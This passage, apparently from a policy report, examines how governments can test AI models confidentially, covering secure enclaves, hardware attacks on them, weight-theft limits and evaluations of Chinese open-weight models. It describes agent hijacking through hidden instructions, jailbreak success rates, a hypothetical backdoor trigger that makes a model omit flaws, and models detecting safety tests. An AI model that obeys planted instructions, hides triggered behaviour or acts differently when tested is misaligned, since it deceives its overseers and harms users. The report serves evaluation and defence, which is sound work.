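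Beers and Toner concluded prematurely that the basic research problems were solved and that developers could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as "conclusive excuses" for refusing access. In the trial, Anthropic could read AISI's evaluation code, and the researcher who proposed the test could see the model's whole architecture, meaning the way its calculations are arranged. A company with a secret architecture would probably have refused on that ground alone. Because the model and the questions were both public, the trial also couldn't show whether a security team would let valuable weights into the enclave.

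### The Gemini pilots of 2026

Two years later, Google did let valuable weights into an enclave. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced on 27 August that outsiders had tested a Gemini model with questions Google could not see. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the fastest and cheapest of a family that was already more than a year old. AVERI ran the first evaluation and Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran the second, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*.

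AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, is a nonprofit led by Miles Brundage, whose framework for auditing AI companies came out in January. AVERI's questions came from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. The benchmark is used to check whether a system's responses to hazardous prompts violate a set of guidelines, according to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*. The pilot used reserved prompts that no model had ever processed. They covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime.

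The enclave ran on a Google Cloud machine with one H100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. Intel's enclave technology, TDX, encrypted the main memory. Google streamed in the weights, and AVERI sent encrypted prompts. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them by hand instead of using MLCommons' automatic judges.

MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), a research digest, reports that AVERI gave Google a confidential assessment, mostly qualitative with some small-scale figures. The partners published no safety score, so the public knows that the method ran from start to finish but doesn't know the results for the model. AVERI took no payment for the work, but it accepts free use of models from Google DeepMind and other developers.

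The evaluation by Singapore's institute is more relevant to in-country testing, because a national institute tested a closed American model without showing the company its questions. The institute used a private set of prompts designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context. Much less is public about this test than about AVERI's.

Trask and colleagues say the enclave slows computing by less than 5 per cent. They take this figure from a 2023 blog post by Nvidia, which makes the chip, and don't report a measurement of their own. Staff time seems to be the larger problem. They name legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck, and hope that checking an enclave will one day be as simple as looking for the lock icon in a web browser. A government testing every new version of a model would presumably have to repeat at least part of the review whenever the inference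 code changed.

### What the testers still had to take on trust

The Google pilots fell short of the full method in three respects, all of which Trask and colleagues disclose.

Some of Google's code was not covered by the list of permitted operations. Rebuilding the model's software entirely from public components would have taken too much engineering for the project, so AVERI could neither inspect nor restrict some proprietary parts. AVERI knowingly accepted that, for those parts, it had to rely on Google's word and whatever limits the rest of the enclave imposed for assurance that no code would copy the questions.

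Outsiders also could not rebuild the enclave's operating system and get the same hash, because each build uses private signing keys that only Google has. Google publishes the source code and the expected hashes, and an outside party has validated the build process. A tester could confirm that the enclave was running Google's official build, but could not independently verify that this build matched the public source.

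The third gap is that Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report in the pilots, whereas the full method has each party check the chip's signature for itself. This meant that the company whose model was being tested also ran the cloud and vouched for the enclave.

That combination weakens the argument that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer would have to collude. The argument is most reassuring when the cloud company has no interest in the test, but Google had an obvious interest in this one. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, and doing so would have risked serious embarrassment for the sake of a benchmark for a cheap model. A government with a list of security flaws in its payment system would have more to lose, and should probably insist on using a cloud company other than the developer and on checking the attestation itself.

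Isaac and colleagues overstate what double-blind tests do for sovereignty when they write that the tests let independent organisations work "without compromising data sovereignty or security". Singapore's institute got confidentiality, subject to the same gaps, but Google owned the machine and could have switched it off.

An enclave alone also doesn't show that the model under test is the one customers get. Beers and Toner mention such a check as a possible later addition, to stop an owner from swapping an audited model for an unaudited one. A hash of the weights would help, because it identifies a version without revealing anything useful about it. But the developer would also have to attest the machines that serve customers to connect that hash to the public service.

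### Tests that suit an enclave

Hiding a test from the developer has drawbacks even when the technology works. After an outside group evaluated one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the evaluators find more if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models, but reply that evaluators could get most of the benefit of that knowledge if developers told them more about the model. They also take seriously the objection that secret tests are hard for the public to judge, and suggest that an independent body could accredit evaluators.

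The method suits tests in which the tester sends a prompt and the model returns text. Scanning payment code is a fairly good fit, because the agency can send the code as text and receive the list of flaws. A cyber capability test is harder, because the model needs tools and a network to attack. The parties would have to put the whole practice network inside the protected environment or let the model's commands leave it. Tests that need the model's internals are harder still, because the tester's code must read the numbers the developer wants to hide.

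Trask and colleagues speculate that enclaves could make cyber tests safer, because if a model tampered with its test environment, the hash would no longer match and the machine would halt. But as they describe the mechanism, the machine calculates the hashes when it loads the software, so it would have to keep recalculating them during the test to catch a later change.

### Fitting a larger model

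The pilot used one GPU, but the strongest models need many. The minimum number needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters times the bytes per parameter, divided by the memory of one GPU and rounded up. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each takes up 1,000 GB. Dividing that by 80 GB per GPU gives 12.5, so the weights alone need at least 13 GPUs.

Developers seldom publish the sizes of closed models, but those of some open-weight models are public. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, reports that GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.7 trillion.

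| Model | Bytes per parameter | Weights | GPUs of 80 GB, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (753 billion parameters) | 1 | 753 GB | 10 |
| Hypothetical model (1 trillion) | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.7 trillion) | 1 | 1,700 GB | 22 |
| Hypothetical model (1 trillion) | 2 | 2,000 GB | 25 |

These are minimum figures. Thirteen GPUs hold 1,040 GB, which leaves only 40 GB beyond the weights. The model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and a long stretch of banking software could need a lot. In practice the trillion-parameter model would probably occupy two servers with eight GPUs each. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of memory, so eight of them hold 1,128 GB, and the same model would just fit in one server.

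Google does not disclose the size of its models, but the published description of the hardware reveals a little about the size of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If all the model's weights were in the memory of a single 80 GB chip, at one byte per parameter, it has fewer than 80 billion parameters.

Spreading a model over many chips makes the enclave harder to secure. The chips have to exchange intermediate results for every token the model produces, and anyone who could read that traffic might learn about both the prompts and the weights. The connections therefore need encryption too, and every chip has to prove that it is genuine. Trask and colleagues call encrypted clusters of H100 and newer B200 chips the next milestone, so the pilots don't show how well the method works on models as large as the ones governments most want to test.

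The report on the 2024 trial warned that even if messages between GPUs in such a cluster are encrypted, their timing could reveal proprietary information about a model. It also left open how a developer and a tester would schedule a large job on shared machines and agree on who pays for it.

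## Can the enclave be trusted when one party owns the machines?

An enclave protects data fairly well against someone who controls a machine's software, but much less well against someone who can physically tamper with its hardware. The enclave matters mainly to the party that doesn't hold the machine, because the party that does can also rely on its own physical security. If the model runs in the developer's cloud, the government relies on the enclave to keep its test material secret, while a developer whose model runs in a government building relies on it to protect the weights.

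Breaking an enclave is supposed to take collusion between the machine's operator and the chip maker. That is less reassuring if one of them has a stake in the test, or if both answer to the same government.

### Trusting the chip maker

Google filled so many roles in the 2026 pilots that the only companies involved that were independent of it were the chip makers, Intel and NVIDIA, which are also American. Singapore's institute therefore had to trust companies that were all subject to the same foreign government. Even if these companies would never conspire with each other, each might obey a secret order from that government without knowing that the others had received one.

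*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an online article whose author works at the blockchain company Ritual, describes how an enclave's data could be exposed if the cloud operator captured it in encrypted form and the chip maker handed over the keys for that particular processor. The author admits this is speculative, because it assumes Intel and AMD keep the root keys of the chips they sell. The legal tool the author has in mind is the national security letter, an American demand for records that comes with a gag order. These letters cover only limited kinds of records, though, so a government that wanted a chip's keys would probably need a stronger legal power or the company's willing help.

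In *AMD SEV-SNP*, Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain that customers of AMD's enclave technology also have to trust that the company put no backdoor in the silicon, keeps its root keys safe, issues authentic certificates and wrote firmware without exploitable flaws. They write that the technology "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". That is a good trade for most businesses, but it is less attractive to a cyber agency if the one party is a company in the country the agency wants to keep its secrets from.

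A government can't check the processor's closed firmware for itself. According to the Ritual author, Google also keeps secret the source code of the firmware that starts its protected virtual machines. Google signs the firmware file, so a customer can confirm that a machine runs Google's version but can't easily find out what that version does.

Keys can also leak without the chip maker's help. Trask and colleagues acknowledge that an enclave's guarantees fail if a chip's secret numbers get out. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers used software alone to extract the secret that AMD's older Milan server chips use to derive their signing keys. Anyone with that secret can forge attestation reports. A tester can avoid this particular failure by refusing reports from Milan chips, but it knows to do so only because the researchers published their findings.

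A government that distrusts the chip maker can put the machine in its own building and disconnect it from outside networks. A backdoor in the chip then could not easily send payment code abroad, although it could still distort the model's answers. The government would no longer need the enclave to protect its own secrets, but the developer would depend on it completely.

### Physical attacks on protected memory

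In the autumn of 2025, researchers published several attacks that defeat enclaves with cheap hardware attached to a server's memory. Two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only on an older type of memory. The third, TEE.fail, works on the type in current servers. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, the technical term for an enclave.)

The TEE.fail researchers, from Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology, extracted cryptographic keys from Intel's and AMD's current enclave technologies, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*. They also defeated NVIDIA's protection for GPUs, which relies on the enclave in the main processor. With stolen attestation keys, they could run AI software on an unprotected GPU and still pass the checks that it was protected. The equipment cost less than $1,000. The attacker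 needs physical access to the server, but only for about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual author.

Intel and AMD replied that their products were never meant to withstand such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists three recent generations of its Xeon server processors as affected and says that physical attacks of this kind remain out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) also calls them out of scope and says the company plans no mitigations. SecurityWeek reported no reply from NVIDIA.

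The manufacturers' decision to exclude physical attacks is defensible for the usual customer, who rents a machine in a guarded data centre. Asad and colleagues point out that this customer already trusts the cloud company to keep people with tools away from the hardware, even though the enclave is designed to withstand hostile software from the same company. But a developer that sends its weights to a foreign government's building needs protection from physical attacks.

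A repair is unlikely soon because the weakness is in how the processors encrypt memory, and manufacturers would have to change the hardware to fix it. Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, considers it unrealistic to wait for such a change. Intel once made a version for consumer machines that resisted such attacks, but discontinued it, partly because of its performance.

Stolen attestation keys are especially dangerous for a developer. An agency could take the keys from one processor and use them to make an unprotected machine look like a genuine enclave. The developer would check the attestation report, find that everything matches and send the weights, which the agency could then copy. The agency could have physically extracted the keys months earlier, so watching the machine closely during the test would not help.

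The Google pilots used the same combination of Intel and NVIDIA technologies that the researchers had broken. But the machine was in Google's data centre, so a physical attack would have threatened the testers' questions, not the weights. An attacker would also have had to get hardware past the guards and install it on a running server. The Ritual author expects this would be hard to do without leaving traces or prompting a whistleblower. Guards may not prevent such an attack in a government building, because they may work for the attacker.

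Google already accepts some of this risk by offering a connected server that runs Gemini 2.5 Flash on customers' premises, although the theft of that model would harm the company much less than the theft of its best one.

### What it takes to keep weights from a state

In 2024 the American research organisation RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, after interviewing 32 experts. RAND (2024) defines each level by the attackers that a system can probably stop:

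- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers who make opportunistic or moderate efforts
- SL3: criminal syndicates and insiders, such as a disgruntled employee
- SL4: most standard operations by the world's leading cyber-capable institutions, which can carry out more than 100 of them a year
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable institutions

RAND first recommends enclaves at SL4, "when available". The same level also calls for more guards, a log of everyone who gains access, a hardware limit on the rate of output, and a ban on bringing devices near the machines that store the weights. Some of these measures compensate for the enclave's weakness. A ban on devices would help stop an attack like TEE.fail, but a government that wanted to steal the weights could ignore the ban in its own building.

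In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) describe the attacker at the highest security level as comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft, which security staff from several AI companies helped develop, calls for air-gapped networks, shielded racks and a rule that nobody enters the most sensitive areas alone. It also calls for AI chips that can detect tampering and perhaps erase their secrets if they do. Current commercial chips don't meet these requirements. The group wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

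RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about machines that only run finished models. RAND thinks developers could build an SL5 site for inference today with proven technology, including links that physically carry data in only one direction. Such a site would be impractical for most commercial services because it would have fixed software, few connections and little physical access. These restrictions would be less of a problem in a test, since evaluators want a fixed version of the model anyway. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so governments cannot order such a site yet.

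A company can't reach SL5 alone, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), because it needs counterintelligence support and secure sites that only a government can provide. A developer whose model runs abroad would therefore need the testing government's security services to keep out other countries' spies, but would have little protection against those services.

RAND's levels probably understate the difficulty when a government hosts the machine. Most of the 2024 analysis assumes that a foreign state tries to take the weights secretly. RAND warns that developers will have a "significantly harder time" in countries whose intelligence services have a history of using state power for such operations on their own soil. A host government controls access to the building, the electricity and the police, and can work on the hardware for as long as it likes.

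Whether a government would use this power is a political question. An ally that stole a model could lose access to every later one, and the stolen copy would soon be out of date. Britain or Australia would therefore have good reason not to do this. But an honest government can still have a corrupt employee or a badly guarded building, and a developer also has to consider who will be in office in five years.

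### Sharing custody of the machine

One response is joint custody, in which neither side can reach the machine alone. The room could have two locks, with each side holding the key to one, and guards from both sides could watch it around the clock. This would make theft by a single employee much harder. It can't physically stop the host government, which can arrest or expel the developer's guards, but it would force the government to act openly. A short warning might be enough to keep the weights from being stolen, because cutting the power destroys the key that encrypts the enclave's memory.

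The closest study of this situation is *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. It considers how foreign inspectors could monitor a data centre that belongs to a state they distrust, and proposes multinational guards, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident equipment. For example, inspectors could seal a component in clear resin containing reflective particles and record the pattern of the particles, which an intruder would find very hard to reproduce. MIRI estimates that the parts for its example design would cost less than 1 per cent as much as the computers they protect, but it based this on three weeks of research, and nobody has tested the whole design.

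MIRI's reasoning also assumes that the risk of being caught deters cheating, which may not hold for the theft of weights. Its inspectors check that a state is keeping an agreement, and the state loses if they catch it cheating even once. A government that wants the weights has to steal them only once, and may not care if the developer later finds a broken seal. Tamper-evident equipment would deter an ally that values the relationship. Against a more determined thief, the developer would need equipment that erases the weights as soon as someone opens it.

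Inspection is easier for a small test than for a large data centre. If a fraction *p* of the machines hide an illicit device and inspectors examine *n* at random, the chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, provided that they never miss a device in a machine they examine. If one machine in ten hides a device, they would need to examine 22 for a 90 per cent chance of finding one. A test might need only two servers, so inspectors could open both before every session. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, material analysis and electrical tests, which find more than a visual check, but a state might still hide something that the inspectors don't recognise.

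The machine could sit at a neutral site in a third country, under an operator that neither side controls. That operator would have less reason to want either secret, which makes the assumption about collusion more plausible again. Like testing at the developer's site, this arrangement suits invented questions better than payment code, because the code would have to leave the country. The chips would probably still come from the same American companies, and the site could become a target for other countries' intelligence services.

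The developer would also want proof that its weights were going to a machine at the agreed site. Standard attestation shows that a chip is genuine, but not who has it. In Sakurai's solution, the organisation that manages the machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique number, and the developer compares that number with the one in the attestation report. This check added only about five milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. Intel has proposed a similar system. Another project, Proof of Cloud, sends people to verify the hardware. The Ritual author says this doesn't scale, but it would be manageable for two servers.

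Such certificates are useful only if the developer trusts the organisation that signs them. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach that organisation's own machines. So a certificate from a well-run neutral site would be valuable, but one from the testing government wouldn't help a developer that distrusts that government.

The developer and the government can also each hold part of the key that decrypts the stored weights. Neither could then decrypt them alone, and a thief who took the disks could not read them. But the enclave needs the whole key to run the model, so splitting it does not protect the weights from a physical attack during the test. Splitting the key also lets the developer block the next session by withholding its part. A government that moved the model onto its own territory to prevent the developer from shutting it off may refuse to split the key.

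A more ambitious method divides the calculation itself among several machines, so that none of them holds a complete secret. The Ritual author warns that this makes the calculation much slower and requires much more network traffic, which would be a serious drawback for a large model.

Short sessions leave less time for things to go wrong, but an attack that takes 15 minutes fits into even a very short test. Short sessions are more useful if the developer brings its own sealed server, watches it the whole time and takes it home afterwards, so that the government never has unlimited time alone with the hardware. But the government would then have to stop the developer from taking the test material home on the server, perhaps by destroying the disks before it leaves.

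### Limiting how fast data can leave

A large model takes up far more space than the answers it gives in a test, so the developer can protect it with a hardware limit on how fast data leaves the machine. Thiergart and colleagues recommend such a limit because it works even if nobody notices that the model is being stolen.

The time needed to steal a model over the link is the model's size divided by the permitted rate. Stealing a 1,000 GB model would take about 11.6 days at 1 MB per second, or about 116 days at 100 kB per second. The table also shows how much a thief could copy out during tests of five and 28 days. Twenty-eight days is roughly the 20 business days in the European code of practice. The table assumes that the thief uses the full permitted rate day and night.

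| Limit | Time for 1,000 GB to leave | Share out after 5 days | Share out after 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MB per second | 11.6 days | 43% | All of it |
| 100 kB per second | 116 days | 4.3% | 24% |
| 10 kB per second | 3.2 years | 0.4% | 2.4% |

A limit of 1 MB per second would thus be too loose for a month-long test, while 10 kB per second would leave a wide margin. The lower limit would still be adequate for many tests, since it allows about 2,500 tokens of English text per second at about four bytes per token.

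The developer should set the limit so that stealing the weights would take much longer than the test. A thief could compress the weights by storing each number with half as many bits, which would halve all the times in the table, though the copy would lose some quality. A thief could also collect pieces over several tests of the same version, so the developer has to count everything that leaves over the whole agreement. The limit does little against distillation, which uses the model's answers, because those are supposed to leave.

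Data might also escape by hidden routes, such as radio signals, sound or the power cables. MIRI argues that inspectors don't have to block these completely. If shielding and jamming limit the leak to 5 kilobits per second, a fairly small model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to get out, and the 1,000 GB model would take about 50 years.

None of these figures apply to someone who reads the weights from the hardware and carries them out on a drive. The limit protects the developer from hackers and from a dishonest employee at a keyboard, but the developer needs guards and inspections to stop anyone who can open the server.

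A limit of this kind gives the government almost no protection, because its secrets are small. A list of security flaws might be 50 kB, which could be sent out in half a second at 100 kB per second, and in 80 seconds even at MIRI's 5 kilobits per second. The government therefore needs to close the outgoing link to the developer completely. A one-way link of the kind RAND recommends would let the developer send in the weights and later updates while nothing came back. The developer would still want a fresh attestation report before sending anything, but the report is a small file that government staff could check and carry out by hand.

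## What changes when the model's weights are public?

When a model's weights are public, the enclave, the guards and the limit on outgoing data are unnecessary, because the weights they protect are no longer secret. Trask and colleagues call it "trivial" to keep test prompts private in this case, since the payment agency can run the model on its own disconnected server. They know of no frontier developer that has given an outside evaluator an unprotected copy of its weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

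The weights give the agency everything that evaluators of closed models have to negotiate for. It can read activations and gradients, fine-tune the model, remove its refusals and test it for as long as it likes. The file doesn't change unless the agency changes it, so a scan in June can use the same model that passed an evaluation in March. If the agency publishes the file's hash, other governments can check that they are testing the same model. The main cost is the hardware, though GLM-5.2 would fit on a single server with eight H200 chips.

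Japan has joined Britain and the United States in running such tests. On 30 October 2026, its AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The institute found the model more than twice as capable as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

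### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

The longest public series of such tests comes from CAISI, which has evaluated Chinese models since 2025. The table gives the main results up to July 2026. Hijacking means hiding instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker instead of its user.

| Models and date of publication | Compared with | Capability | Hijacking | Malicious requests |
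|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 (September 2025) | GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss, Opus 4 | Best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | R1-0528 12 times more likely to obey the attacker than US frontier models | R1-0528 complied with 94% under a common jailbreak; US models with 8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (December 2025) | GPT-5, Opus 4, gpt-oss, three DeepSeek models | 40% on Cybench, a hacking test; GPT-5 scored 73.5% | No result | No result |
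| DeepSeek V4 Pro (May 2026) | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 mini, Opus 4.6 | About 8 months behind the US frontier | No result | No result |
| GLM-5.2 (July 2026) | Mainly Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | Similar to GPT-5.2, then 6 months old; in cyber, to Opus 4.6, then 4 months old | No public attack succeeded | Refused most openly malicious cyber requests, but never refused to build exploits |
| Kimi K3, jointly with AISI (July 2026) | Leading US models, unnamed; GLM-5.2 | 32% on ExploitBench, an exploit-building test; GLM-5.2 scored 24% | No result | Safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks |

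The DeepSeek results of 2025 were the most alarming. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' login details. But NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* doesn't read as neutral. It omits where the models ran, and it quotes Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Officials in Delhi or Canberra could make the same argument about relying on American models. CAISI is part of Lutnick's department, and a presidential plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models.

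None of this makes the measurements wrong, but another government has good reason to repeat them before acting on them. It can repeat them on the Chinese models by downloading the same files, but it would need the developers' help to do so for most of the American ones.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and ran them on CAISI's own cloud-based servers, sending nothing to Z.ai. They queried the American models through the developers' cloud services. CAISI therefore had full control of the foreign models but depended on the American developers for access to theirs.

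GLM-5.2 did much better against hijacking than DeepSeek's models had. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. It then used an automated system to search for attacks tailored to each model, and GLM-5.2 resisted these longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious cyber requests, but it never refused in ten tasks that involved building an exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did.

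When CAISI compared refusals, it left the American companies' filters on and added none to the Chinese models. That fairly reflects what people get, because OpenAI's customers get the filters and people who download GLM-5.2 do not, but it is a poorer measure of how well each company trained its model to refuse. A ministry that hosts GLM-5.2 could also add its own filter. As CAISI points out, anyone who hosts an open-weight model can remove its refusals, so CAISI's results for such a model show only how easy it is to misuse through prompts.

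### How CAISI measures the gap in months

CAISI uses a method from school examinations to estimate how far one model trails another. It treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as a question with difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success depends only on θ − δ. It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the scores, and looks for the American model that reached the same ability earlier.

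CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and GPT-5.5 at 1,260, on a scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by 10^(460/400), or about 14, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 per cent of the time. V4 Pro's ability was close to that of GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was level with American models that were only two months old. CAISI committed to its list of tests before it saw any results, so it did not pick the ones that made DeepSeek look bad. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond, a science test, so a badly set up server is unlikely to explain the difference. The disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On GPQA-Diamond, V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, an unpublished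 CAISI test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78.

CAISI found the same pattern with GLM-5.2, which trailed GPT-5.5 by 6 points on a public software test and by 36 on PortBench. Chinese developers training on the public tests would explain this pattern. But an American model, Opus 4.8, also beat GPT-5.5 on the public test and trailed it by 17 points on PortBench, so at least part of GLM-5.2's gap probably reflects what PortBench measures. Outsiders can't determine the cause, because CAISI has to keep PortBench secret for it to be useful.

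UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot AI, its developer, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Because of how the model was hosted, the two institutes could run only some of their cyber tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from a single benchmark. For a few days, they had a milder form of the problem they have with any closed model.

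Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models in the tests the institutes could run. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-building tasks, while the American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the American models, though it completed the attack in one of ten attempts. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives the American average on the exploit tasks as 76.2 per cent and notes that the institutes did not name those models. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the comparison used models that people can buy.

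GLM-5.3 is the latest Chinese model in NIST's list of CAISI publications. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI judged it the most cyber-capable open-weight release so far. Anthropic also tested the model. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Anthropic sells a competing product and was comparing a service that has added safeguards with model weights alone, but an independent test by Irregular, a security research firm, also found the model dangerous. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that it completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, Irregular's best result for an open model.

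### What possession of the weights leaves open

Holding a model's weights does not let the agency rule out hidden behavior, because nobody can yet read weights the way a programmer reads source code. Suppose somebody trained a model to report flaws in code, but to omit one type of error when the code contains the name of a particular payment system. The agency could test the model on thousands of other programs and find nothing wrong.

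A clean test proves little about rare behaviour. If an agency runs *n* random prompts and gets no bad answers, it can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 3/*n* of prompts would produce one. After 10,000 clean prompts, that limit is 0.03 per cent, which still allows for about 300 bad answers a year if the agency runs a million prompts. This calculation assumes that the test prompts resemble the real ones, but a saboteur would choose a trigger that testers are unlikely to try, such as a date next year.

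The results in the table include no planted trigger, but CAISI's benchmarks measure skill, refusals and resistance to attack, so they would detect one only by luck. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, warned that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary evaluations do not detect. In one innocent example, Kimi K2 Thinking's answers to CAISI's questions on politically sensitive subjects agreed with about 26 per cent of the Party's talking points in Chinese and 7 per cent in English, so an evaluator who tested it only in English would have called it relatively uncensored.

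A closed model could contain a trigger too, but public weights let the agency use gradients to search for it. The agency can also limit the damage by running the model on a disconnected machine, where it cannot send the payment code to anyone. The worst it can do there is miss a flaw or suggest a bad repair. A second scan with a model from an unrelated developer would catch many omissions, and engineers should review the repairs anyway.

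Public weights also don't stop a model from recognising a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* that the research group Neo Research found this ability in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Running the model privately helps somewhat, because the agency can test it with its own real code and working instructions without showing them to a foreign company.

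A result for the downloaded file doesn't necessarily hold for the service the developer sells. CAISI warns that testing the models through Z.ai's or DeepSeek's own services, or through other companies that host them, might give different results, especially on security and safeguards. A host can add filters or hidden instructions, or serve a compressed version to save money. CAISI tested a compressed GLM-5.2, with each number stored in half the usual space, because Z.ai appeared to serve that version. A ministry whose staff use DeepSeek's app therefore learns rather little from a test of the weights, and nothing about what happens to the prompts the app sends to China.

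An evaluation of the original model doesn't cover modified copies. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, counts more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. Someone can adapt a model, rename it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. The government can quickly check whether a supplier's file is the one it tested by comparing hashes.

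The weights do not come with the training data either. An evaluator can't tell from a good score whether the developer trained on the test, whether someone slipped poisoned text into the data, or how much of the model's ability comes from distilling American models. Unpublished tests such as PortBench give some protection against the first problem. To investigate poisoning or distillation, a government would need records that only the developer has, so a full evaluation still requires the developer's cooperation even when the weights are public.

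### The case for relying on open-weight models

Governments could avoid most of these disputes by using only models they can download. Some are moving in that direction. RUSI notes that Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, and that Huawei markets DeepSeek to customers in Africa and Latin America. India has also turned to substitutes while it waits for fuller access to Mythos. The merits of this choice depend largely on how far open models trail closed ones.

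The best recent evidence is UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, which compared the two models on new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. The models performed about equally well on three networks, and neither completed the hardest one. Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 dates from June and Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro in November, a lag of about five months. AISI concludes that its July estimate of four to seven months has broadly held. Anthropic has since built stronger models than Mythos 5.

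*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's tasks and that each successful attack cost about $42 to run. Both facts are bad for defenders in general but convenient for a cyber agency, which would otherwise have to ask a developer to relax its safeguards.

The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and says that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example is an American developer's finding that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview, which had come out five months earlier. That gap hardly contradicts the older estimate. The committee's claim that the lag is no longer safe is stronger, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a model like GLM-5.3 for a few thousand dollars.

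The gap may be smaller for scanning than these comparisons suggest, because they mostly measure attack. The payment agency needs a model that finds flaws more than one that turns them into working exploits. KrASIA reports Z.ai's own scores for GLM-5.3 on both skills. On CyberGym, in which a model reads source code and has to find and verify vulnerabilities, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 and Mythos 5 scored 78.0. Both are public tests, where CAISI has found that Chinese developers' results overstate their models' abilities. The weaker ExploitBench score also matters to the agency, because a working exploit is often the quickest way to convince a bank that a flaw is serious. Still, if the CyberGym result holds up even roughly, an agency running GLM-5.3 in a locked room would give up little in its search for flaws.

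An agency that relies on open weights would lose the head start that early access to a closed model can give, because it gets each new ability on the same day as criminals do. Anthropic let selected defenders use Mythos Preview before comparable models were public, and Fasano and colleagues say that they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software with it. Suppose the agency finds a serious flaw on the day an open model is released, and the banks need 90 days to repair it. The banks would be exposed for all 90 days. If the agency had found the flaw five months earlier with a closed model of the same strength, the banks would have finished the repair about 60 days before criminals got the open model.

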